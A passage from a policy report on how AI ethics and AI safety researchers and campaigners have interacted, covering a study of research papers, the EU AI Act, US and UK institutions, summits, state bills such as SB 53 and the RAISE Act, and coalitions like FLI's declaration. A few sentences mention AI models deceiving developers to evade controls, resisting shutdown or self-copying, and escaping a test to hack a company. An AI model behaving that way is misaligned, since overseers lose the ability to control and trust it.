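Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think each mode can be useful. Confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, but it can also turn into personal attacks. Disengagement lets people get on with their work but leaves caricatures of the other side unchallenged. In coexistence, researchers share a conference or divide up a project (one group handles fairness, another alignment) without asking how the parts affect each other. In bridge-building, people state openly where they disagree and look for problems they can work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridge-building,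 at least for shared research problems. Kasirzadeh had also signed the extinction statement, so she has taken part in both communities.

The names of the modes imply attitudes that the scores cannot establish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a researcher studying how a model represents numbers may have no reason to bring up racial bias. Some disengaged papers did mention the other field. Among all ethics papers, 75% never mentioned safety and another 21% mentioned it only in passing. Among all safety papers, 60% never mentioned ethics and another 34% mentioned it only in passing. The label "radical confrontation" would apply even to a courteous paper that carefully examined the other field's arguments but did not combine the two fields' concerns.

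The scoring was also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers, including every paper that the model first put in one of the three rare modes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they and the model scored only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't reflect independent judgments. The researchers checked only 100 of the disengaged papers. If just 1% of all the disengaged papers belonged in the three rare modes, those modes would gain about 34 papers, a fifth more than they have now. A random sample of 100 disengaged papers would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

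However, no plausible correction would make confrontation common. Papers that took a coexisting or bridge-building approach outnumbered confrontational ones four to one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recorded the positions taken on particular risks and remedies in papers from the three rare modes. Of 1,254 judgments, 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified acceptances, and only about 1% were rejections.

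The researchers are therefore more separate than hostile. The hostility comes from a small number of people and mostly from one side, since 26 of the 32 confronting papers were about ethics. In some of those papers, researchers argue that people who worry about losing control of AI assume it works much better than it does. The study probably underestimates the hostility because it leaves out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where people tend to be ruder than in conference papers. It also doesn't cover disarmament campaigners.

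Researchers who engage with the other field write about values more often than those who don't. About three in ten of the bridging and confronting papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. Researchers trying to bridge the fields might take a safety technique that trains models on human preferences and ask whose preferences to use, while those confronting the other field might deny that anyone can combine so many conflicting values into one target. A fifth of the disengaged papers were about making models resistant to attack, but none of the bridging or confronting papers were. Researchers have discussed each other's principles more than they have shared tools, which limits how much practical help either field has given the other.

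Safety and ethics researchers might need to argue more about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Safety researchers tend to worry that criminals will misuse these models. Ethics researchers are more likely to ask who will control AI if only a few companies have it, and whether poorer people will be able to afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want technical research that deals with both concerns, since a safeguard designed for one may make the other worse.

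Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, and they do more to connect the two fields. This finding is more relevant to the influence of present-harm campaigns on catastrophic-risk work, and it fits the earlier observation that safety papers have moved closer in meaning to ethics papers over time. It suggests that AI ethics has had some influence on AI safety, though a passing citation may be only a courtesy. The influence is also limited, because most safety papers never mention ethics.

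Beyond citations, Baum hoped that people who took up AI ethics would go on to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Any who did would be among the mixed authors, but neither study reports which subject those authors started with. Their publication records could show this. If most of them wrote about fairness first and safety later, and did so more often than other computer scientists took up safety in the same years, AI ethics would have been a route into work on catastrophic risk. The 51% would not support Baum's hope if most went the other way, or began with papers about chatbots that happened to match both sets of keywords.

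## How governments grouped present harms and catastrophic risks

A government that regulates AI has to decide whether the same law or agency will handle both biased hiring software and models that could help someone make a weapon. The European Union drafted a law on present harms and added rules on catastrophic risk during negotiations. In the United States, President Biden addressed both in one executive order. Britain set up an institute and a summit mainly for catastrophic risks and left bias largely to existing regulators. If earlier campaigns on present harms helped later work on catastrophic risk anywhere, they most likely did so in the EU.

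### Red lines in Brussels

In June 2018, the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the Zalando algorithm developer Urs Bergmann, were to propose "red lines" that nobody in Europe should cross. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta list several that came out of the pair's workshops: research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

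According to the law firm Freshfields, a leaked draft from the High-Level Expert Group on AI had a section of red lines for things that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft it published in December 2018, the group instead called these subjects "critical concerns" and admitted that its members disagreed about how serious they were. It still warned that autonomous weapons could set off an uncontrollable arms race, and it backed the European Parliament's call for a binding common position on such weapons.

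The experts next considered the distant future, including artificial consciousness and AGI that improves itself without supervision. They explained in a footnote that a system able to build its own more powerful successors might depart from human values even if its designers had been careful. They thought the probability might be very low, but they wanted to invest in reducing the uncertainty. The European ethics process had thus given self-improving AGI a place in official policy more than four years before the 2023 statement on extinction.

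Two well-known scholars of AI ethics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, then helped to remove most of it by threatening to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in, according to Klöver and Fanta. The final guidelines of April 2019 kept a short paragraph recommending regular assessments, with a footnote recording that many of the experts considered superintelligence and similar ideas unrealistic. This is unusually direct evidence of people in AI ethics hindering work on catastrophic risk, although it comes mainly from the losing side. Metzinger was an ethicist too, so the profession was divided. Häggström (2019) had helped Metzinger prepare text that the group did not adopt, and shared his disappointment.

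Some ethicists objected to discussing superintelligence, but the opponents of the red lines were companies, which objected to firm limits of any kind. Half of the 52 experts came from companies or their lobbying associations. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC blamed the head of Digitaleurope, an association of technology companies, for getting the term "red lines" removed. DIGITALEUROPE (2019) described its part in the drafting as hard work to find consensus.

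The guidelines were not binding, which limits how much harm the cuts could have done. Influence also ran the other way, because the experts took their ethical principles from a project that had surveyed earlier lists, including FLI's Asilomar Principles.

### From uses to models

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as choosing whom to hire, and leave most others alone. Anyone selling a high-risk system would first have to check it against the requirements, much as makers of toys and lifts do. Sorting by use suited campaigners against bias, who could point to particular uses that hurt people, but it did not work for a language model with uses as varied as writing job adverts, essays and computer code. According to minutes in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a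 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, because the law regulated only high-risk uses.

Governments began to fill this gap before ChatGPT existed. Slovenia, which chaired the EU's Council of Ministers in late 2021, introduced an article on general-purpose systems, and France proposed actual requirements in 2022. The Future of Life Institute wanted much more. In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), it asked for independent checks before sale and for developers to assess how people might misuse their systems.

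FLI pointed out that researchers had found anti-Muslim bias in a general-purpose model, and that such a flaw could spread to every news article, school lesson or chatbot built on the model. It also mentioned a chatbot that had told a person to commit suicide, and quoted ALLAI, a responsible-AI organisation, on the burden that small firms would bear if the original developers had no obligations. Although FLI is an existential-risk organisation, it did not mention extinction. It used other people's research on present harms to argue for duties that would also be useful against catastrophe. FLI could have made a different argument, but this one needed no new principle in a law built on product safety and rights.

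AI ethics organisations soon asked for the same inclusion. In April 2023, weeks after attacking FLI's pause letter, Timnit Gebru joined researchers from the AI Now Institute and elsewhere in a brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023). They argued that companies make important choices about data and design long before anyone builds an application, so a law covering only applications would apply too late. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed. Later that year, near the end of the negotiations, rights groups including Avaaz asked for compulsory fundamental rights impact assessments and binding rules on general-purpose models. The two sides now supported the same policy for different reasons, which is close to what Stix and Maas had recommended, though they seem to have arrived at it separately.

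Companies lobbied hard against such rules. Google complained that the French proposal shifted the whole burden onto developers, and Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. In September 2022 the American government warned that the requirements would sometimes be impossible to meet. OpenAI also argued that year that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. The Council responded in December by leaving the Commission to settle the details later.

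ChatGPT then made postponement harder to defend. Its popularity surprised European legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). By June 2023 Parliament had proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", its name for broadly capable models that others adapt. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI that year, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). In the autumn France, Germany and Italy opposed regulating foundation models. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) attributes this mainly to a wish to protect two European companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory emphasises lobbying by large American technology companies, which is compatible with that explanation.

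These dates fit poorly with Kayser-Bril's argument that companies used talk of extinction to get a weaker AI Act. The companies had been fighting the general-purpose rules since 2022, mostly by complaining about costs, harm to innovation and who should be responsible. The Future of Life Institute, which talked about losing control of civilisation, was lobbying for those rules. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* called exempting foundation models "a dangerous misstep".

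### Could the general-purpose rules have passed alone?

Under a deal that negotiators reached in December 2023, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk in any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, which at the time meant only the most advanced models, such as GPT-4. The definition of systemic risk, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces, covers harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Legislators' examples include both major accidents and the spread of discriminatory content.

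These rules probably could not have passed by then as a separate law. The AI Act took 32 months to get from proposal to deal. At the same pace, a separate law proposed in June 2023 would have reached a deal in February 2026. European politics had changed by that time. In November 2025, three months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules to help businesses.

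A separate law would also have been easier to block. Four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can stop a law in the Council, and France, Germany and Italy represent about 47% between them, so they would have needed one more country. But in late 2023 they could not easily block the foundation-model rules without risking the rest of the Act, including the present-harm provisions that made the package worth saving. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) describes how close the dispute came to ending the whole agreement, and the outcome stayed uncertain until governments approved the text in February 2024.

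The EU can legislate faster in an emergency, and ministers alarmed by ChatGPT might have done so if they had not already been considering a bill. They might also have written a law better suited to catastrophic risk. The best argument for this concerns ESM3, a model that designs proteins and might make it easier to build biological weapons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that the Act's strictest duties do not seem to apply to ESM3, because of ambiguities in the law and a narrow reading of "general-purpose" in the Commission's guidelines. Legislators had created that category for models with no specific intended use. A law written from the start about dangerous capabilities would have had less reason to depend on whether a model was general. The Act also exempts military AI, so it did not help the campaign against autonomous weapons.

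Once the rules on systemic risk existed, present harms became less central to them. The Commission asked independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write a code of practice explaining how developers could comply. Rights groups disliked the code from the start. The digital rights organisation CDT (2024) complained that the first draft put "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" ahead of current risks to people's rights. The third draft made assessing some risks optional. According to Tech Policy Press, these included discrimination and risks to privacy and freedom of expression, but also major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, so the change affected more than AI ethics concerns.

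The final code, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. The drafters reasoned that a developer often cannot know how others will use its model, so the companies that build products from it should answer for violations of rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that the Act's duty to report serious incidents explicitly includes breaches of fundamental rights. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that other companies' duties did not excuse the developer from its own.

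The evidence here gives real support to the complaint that concern about catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms, the reverse of the effect this report mainly examines. Talk of extinction may not be the main cause, since Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes a successful industry campaign for a weaker code, and companies have less work to do when fewer risks are compulsory. But people concerned with catastrophe kept most of what they wanted from the law, while the rights groups that had helped pass it did not, and those groups may be less willing to help next time.

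### Biden's executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It told federal agencies to advise landlords and government contractors on avoiding discrimination by algorithms, and it dealt with fraud, privacy and lost jobs. It also used the Defense Production Act to make companies report the results of safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. ESM3, which took about 10^24 operations to train, exceeded that threshold but fell below the European one of 10^25.

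The executive order pleased people who had been arguing with each other all summer. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that hypothetical dangers were taking up legislators' attention, called it quite comprehensive. But wide support matters less for an executive order than for a law, because a president can issue an order, and the next president can cancel it, without anyone's vote.

Donald Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That wording fits the claim that work on bias exposed work on safety to a backlash against "woke AI". But Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, on subjects including immigration and the climate. He would very likely have cancelled an order that covered only dangerous capabilities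 if he had thought it burdened American companies.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a better test. This technical agency measured racial differences in the accuracy of facial recognition in 2019, published guidance on bias in 2022, and released a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. That November, the Biden administration chose NIST to house its new AI Safety Institute. The earlier work had given NIST experience with AI and contacts among the people who study it, the kind of institutional inheritance Baum had hoped for. It also meant that the new institute belonged to an agency with a record of work on bias.

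In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the institute's outside partners. The instructions removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills NIST wanted and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". If officials had objected only to fairness work, they could have kept "AI safety". They evidently saw all three terms as parts of one political programme, which supports Krueger's observation that the administration came to treat AI safety as a form of wokeness.

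In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. It also told the renamed centre to test advanced models for threats to national security, and recommended research into interpreting and controlling AI. Within six months of the revocation, officials had separated the subjects that Biden had combined and had kept much of the work that mattered to existential-risk advocates.

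They did not bring back compulsory reporting of safety tests, which was probably the order's most valuable provision for catastrophic risk. This is hard to blame on the association with bias work. The administration opposed regulating AI, and a legal duty to report is regulation, whereas testing by a government centre with companies' cooperation places little burden on them. California's SB 1047 had no rules on bias, and it still failed under a Democratic governor. The association with bias work probably led to the institute's name change and some months of uncertainty, but opposition to regulation explains the more important loss of compulsory reporting at least as well.

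The centre also interpreted security broadly. When it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it looked at how easily attackers could hijack them and how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. The administration was still checking AI for political slant, though it had stopped checking for the kinds of bias that AI ethics researchers study.

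### Britain's institute

Britain was one of the first countries to have an official body for AI ethics, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which opened in 2018 and published a long review of algorithmic bias in 2020. When Rishi Sunak's government became worried about advanced AI in 2023, it created a new taskforce with £100 million rather than building on the centre. The taskforce recruited researchers from AI companies and universities, and became the AI Safety Institute that November.

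Britain's experience counts against the claim that governments need an ethics institution before they can create one for catastrophic risk, since Britain had an ethics institution and mostly bypassed it. But Britain created an institute, whereas the EU passed a law. The British institute began with no legal power to demand access to models, so its early tests depended on companies' consent. Sunak could quickly supply the money and determination needed to set up an institute, but a statute needs a majority, which the earlier European work helped to secure.

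The separation was never complete. The institute's first plans included research on AI's effects on society, as well as on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ministers wanted it to work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, so the government had kept the present harms that police deal with while dropping those that AI ethics researchers had done most to publicise.

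Work on catastrophic risk benefited from this. Unlike Biden's order, the institute survived a change of governing party, in 2024, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The parties had less to disagree about because the institute did not regulate companies and had little to do with discrimination. However, Labour did not want to undo Sunak's policy on AI safety, so nobody knows whether the institute would have survived a hostile government. Groups that campaign against discrimination would have little reason to defend the institute, because bias is outside its remit.

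### From Bletchley to Delhi

Sunak's other project was the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered AI's wider effects on society, including elections, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise these wider harms, but thought national governments and existing international bodies could deal with them better. This division of labour is reasonable, since a country can ban a biased hiring tool on its own but needs other countries' cooperation to protect itself from a dangerous model built abroad.

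More than a hundred organisations and individuals nevertheless called the summit a missed opportunity in a joint letter, complaining that it left out the people AI affects most. Existential-risk advocates did gain from the narrow agenda, as the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentions bias and privacy, so even the narrowest of the summits included present harms in its text.

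At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to safety as official goals, but work on catastrophic risk still advanced. Sixteen companies promised to publish plans stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable and what they would do if they could not keep a model below it. Governments also agreed to connect their safety institutes in a network. A broader agenda evidently need not weaken work on catastrophic risk, at least while the safety institutes and the companies are still preparing most of the detail.

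Grouping present harms with catastrophic risks weakened attention to catastrophic risks at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The French government organised the summit around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety fell mostly under trust. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text did too little on national security. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation and ideological bias in AI.

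India called the February 2026 meeting in Delhi the AI Impact Summit. One of its seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI", and the others covered subjects such as jobs, science and wider access to computing power. The working groups are not strictly comparable to Bletchley's roundtables, but the share of the programme about catastrophic risk had clearly fallen a long way in little more than two years.

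This is evidence that other concerns crowded out catastrophic risk, but it isn't strongly linked to the earlier campaigns. France wanted investment for its AI companies, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. Neither aim came from campaigns against biased algorithms. Campaigners on present harms had asked for a broader agenda and got one, but much of what was added concerned economic growth.

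## Do allies won on present harms support action on catastrophic risk?

A summit can cover every kind of AI harm at once, but people have to decide whether to support a bill about catastrophic risk. American legislators have considered several such bills since 2024. If campaigns on present harms won allies for later work on catastrophic risk, some of the groups that fought biased algorithms, job losses or harm to children should have backed these bills. The table lists some of the best-known supporters of three state bills and of a Senate vote that stopped Congress from overriding state laws on AI.

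| Measure | Supporters known for other causes | Supporters focused on catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Encode Justice, Economic Security Project Action, SAG-AFTRA, National Organization for Women | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| Senate vote to delete a ban on state AI laws | Parents' groups, musicians, unions, civil rights groups | Future of Life Institute | Passed 99–1, July 2025 |
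| SB 53, California | Encode, Economic Security Project Action | Secure AI Project | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Encode, parents' groups | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | Signed in a weaker form, December 2025 |

Groups from other causes supported all four. It is harder to say whether their support was decisive, and that seems to depend on whether they were trying to pass or block something.

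### One senator and two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for dangerous capabilities and be able to shut them down. It would also have allowed the state to sue a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Another, Economic Security Project Action, campaigns mainly on incomes and monopolies.

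The third sponsor, Encode Justice, is probably the best example of a campaign on present harms that led to work on catastrophic risk. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while she was still at school, to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that predict defendants' risk, which she feared would be racially biased. Four years later, Encode was sponsoring a bill about models that might help someone build a weapon. Baum had expected people to move from present harms to catastrophic risk in this way. ChatGPT may have prompted the change, but without the bail campaign, the organisation of young activists that took up the new subject would not have existed. Encode is only one organisation, though, and none of the leading AI ethics institutes sponsored the bill with it.

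The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. On 17 September 2024, Newsom went to the union's headquarters and signed two other bills, which protect performers from digital copies of themselves. He vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later. Allies with their own demands are easy to divide, because a governor can give them what they want most and still reject the bill they support alongside other groups.

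One of Newsom's stated reasons for the veto was that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Campaigners against bias had favoured much the same focus on use in Europe, where the first draft of the AI Act classified systems that way. The campaigners probably did not cause the veto, since large companies and several members of Congress had lobbied for a veto and Newsom could have found another reason. But he was able to draw on a way of thinking about AI that developed around present harms to make a respectable argument against a law on catastrophic risk.

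Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and protect whistleblowers. Encode and Economic Security Project Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm as the third sponsor.

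SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, state and governor, and shared two of their three sponsors. Both also had allies from other causes, so those allies cannot explain why only SB 53 became law. The content had changed a great deal, as Wiener had dropped the shutdown requirement and the new liability for catastrophes. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had also appointed a panel of experts, which recommended more transparency. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, after giving SB 1047 only cautious approval.

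Allies might still have been necessary, but union influence is a poor explanation for SB 53. Two weeks after signing it, Newsom vetoed a bill that unions wanted much more, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers.

SB 53's incident reporting rules suit AI safety groups much better than AI ethics groups. Developers have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but they do not have to report one that wrongly denies people housing. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so victims and their lawyers could not use them even if they covered housing denials.

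### Parents and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, wanted to ban the release of any advanced model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. That December, more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill without changes. Some of them blamed chatbots or social media for their children's deaths. The parents had good reason to distrust technology companies, but the bill would not have addressed the kind of harm their families had suffered.

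Their letter is good evidence that people who care about a present harm will support a measure against catastrophe, but they did not get the bill they asked for. Hochul signed it later that month on condition that legislators amend it to look more like SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

By then Bores was running for Congress, and a political group funded by AI investors and executives had named him its first target. He later lost a primary that centred on AI safety, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Many things can decide one primary, but other legislators may conclude that a broad alliance cannot protect them from the industry's money.

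### Blocking federal preemption

AI companies would prefer one set of national rules to fifty sets of state rules, so they have asked Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband funding.

Opposition to the ban was broad. Forty state attorneys general opposed it, and 141 organisations signed a joint letter against it, including the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights litigation group, and a union of Google employees. FLI also opposed the ban, as did Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against imitating musicians' voices and worried about companies exploiting children. She briefly agreed to a compromise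 with Ted Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for child safety and performers' likenesses, but then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

This is the clearest case of allies on present harms helping work on catastrophic risk. No state yet had a law in force against catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so a campaign about those risks alone would have had very little to defend, whereas musicians and parents were defending laws that senators could name. Three months after the vote, California adopted SB 53, which the ban would have made unenforceable or very expensive to enforce.

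The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. The ban had clearly failed by the time they voted, and even Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. Blocking a law also takes less agreement than passing one. Five groups that each want to keep a different state law will all oppose a federal ban that threatens all five laws, but perhaps only one group will campaign for a new law on advanced models.

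An alliance like this is also easy to split by exempting the laws that some members care about most. Blackburn's compromise would have protected child-safety laws and left most others exposed to preemption. After an attempt to add preemption to a defence bill failed, President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. Parents' groups could accept such an exemption without losing anything they had campaigned for, which would leave SB 53 with fewer defenders.

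Some parents have refused this kind of bargain in advance. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, wants Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. She told Curi that the parents of social media's victims would not accept a good version of the bill in exchange for "a bad AI law". Congress has not yet offered them that trade, so the promise is untested.

The December order also gives some support to the view that earlier campaigns hindered work on catastrophic risk. Trump's main example of a bad state law was Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, which he claimed might force AI models to produce "false results". The act was one of AI ethics advocates' biggest state victories, and Trump used it to justify attacking state AI laws in general, including those on catastrophic risk. He would probably have found another example if Colorado had done nothing,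 because companies had been asking for preemption for months. Still, the discrimination law gave opponents of state regulation something to criticize, while laws about children and musicians won Republican support for it.

The federal government has since acted on advanced models without passing a law. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework that lets the government review their most advanced models. Officials could reach this agreement by bargaining with companies alone, so they did not need a broad alliance. But the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether companies follow it and would struggle to defend it if a later president dropped it.

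### What people signed

Public statements show who is willing to be associated with a cause, although signing one takes much less effort than working on a bill. The largest recent one is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. It has 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the 2023 pause letter, though 5,000 came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

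Stuart Russell and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the call to prohibit superintelligence for different reasons. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell, who wanted proper safety measures because developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction. Gordon-Levitt complained instead about companies that want AI to "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, which he thought was what they really meant by superintelligence. Stix and Maas recommended this kind of alliance, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. The two men might still disagree about a law that let companies build superintelligence safely but did nothing about advertising to children.

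The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried for a wider agreement in January 2026. It invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a reposted news report, describes conservative academics and church leaders sitting beside union representatives, and Bernie Sanders's supporters beside Trump's. In March, FLI published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles whose "spirit" the signatories agree with.

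Seven of the 33 principles come under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge". They include an off-switch for powerful systems, a ban on AI that can copy itself or resist shutdown, and the same conditional prohibition of superintelligence as in the October statement. One of the seven is only about companies describing their products honestly, so perhaps six concern loss of control. The other 26 deal with matters such as monopolies, children's attachment to chatbots, privacy and legal liability. None of the 33 mentions extinction, bias or discrimination.

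Including superintelligence does not seem to have made the list unpopular. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters that FLI published with the principles, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until somebody proves it safe, compared with 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. Respondents chose between opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026), so the results depend on how attractively FLI worded each one. The poll also doesn't measure how much people would give up for either aim.

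The organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the union federation AFL-CIO, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Parents RISE! and PauseAI. Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to control their own data, added that some of the liability and competition provisions would need working out before they could become policy. This is a milder version of the danger Stix and Maas saw in vague agreements. For example, a union and a free-market conservative can both oppose AI monopolies but disagree once somebody proposes a way to break one up.

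In September 2026 FLI helped to found another alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 member organisations on four continents. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". It plans five programmes: coordinating policy, designing better AI systems, helping countries other than the United States and China to cooperate, testing messages and changing markets. All five might help to prevent a catastrophe, but none is specifically about losing control of AI.

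Team Human, which launched in October, returned to a single demand. Its supporters, who are online video makers, call for a worldwide slowdown of AI through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to politicians in Washington and Brussels. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* lists scams, deepfakes and the copying of artists as reasons for concern, then killer robots and extinction. Of three creators whose reasons appear there, one was alarmed by AI models that escaped a test and hacked a company, another wanted to protect the environment, and the third wanted to fight misinformation.

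Loss of control is therefore central to the two statements that each make a single demand, and a smaller part of the two broader alliances. This may be because organisations answer to their members. An actor can sign a sentence about superintelligence for personal reasons, but a teachers' union will want something about children and jobs in any document it signs. Each new organisation makes the alliance look stronger but also gives the founders another subject to cover.

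### Who stayed away

The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did not endorse the declaration. The first two are not members of the Pro-Human AI Coalition either. In 2017 the ACLU's director, Anthony Romero, signed FLI's Asilomar Principles, so FLI had once reached at least some people on that side of the argument.

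These organisations are not opposed to alliances in general. AI Now Institute belongs to a separate coalition that opposes letting technology companies write the rules for AI. Other members include the Algorithmic Justice League, several racial justice groups and a group of Amazon employees. The American Federation of Teachers is also a member and endorsed the declaration, so a large organisation can evidently work with both sides.

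Nobody has established why the others stayed away. The lack of any principle on discrimination would be reason enough for a group founded to fight it. So would the presence of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the individual signatories. If either explanation is correct, FLI may have lost possible allies in AI ethics by gaining allies on the right. A principle against biased algorithms could have brought in some of these groups, but conservatives who regard such rules as political might then have left.

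One AI ethics figure, AI Now Institute co-founder Meredith Whittaker, did sign. In 2023 she had dismissed existential risk as a ghost story, but the document she signed three years later would prohibit superintelligence for now. She may have changed her mind about the danger, or she may have signed because she liked the other 32 principles. Only a change of mind would strengthen existential-risk advocates' argument, but either way her signature adds a respected critic of the industry to their side.

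The disarmament campaign has almost as little presence in the declaration. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Stop Killer Robots endorsed it. Mark Gubrud, an academic who warned early about autonomous weapons, and Beatrice Fihn, who used to lead the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, signed as individuals. One principle, "Meaningful Human Control", uses the weapons campaign's phrase and applies it to all AI systems. But the declaration has no principle on autonomous weapons, apart from the rule that AI must not be able to control weapons of mass destruction.

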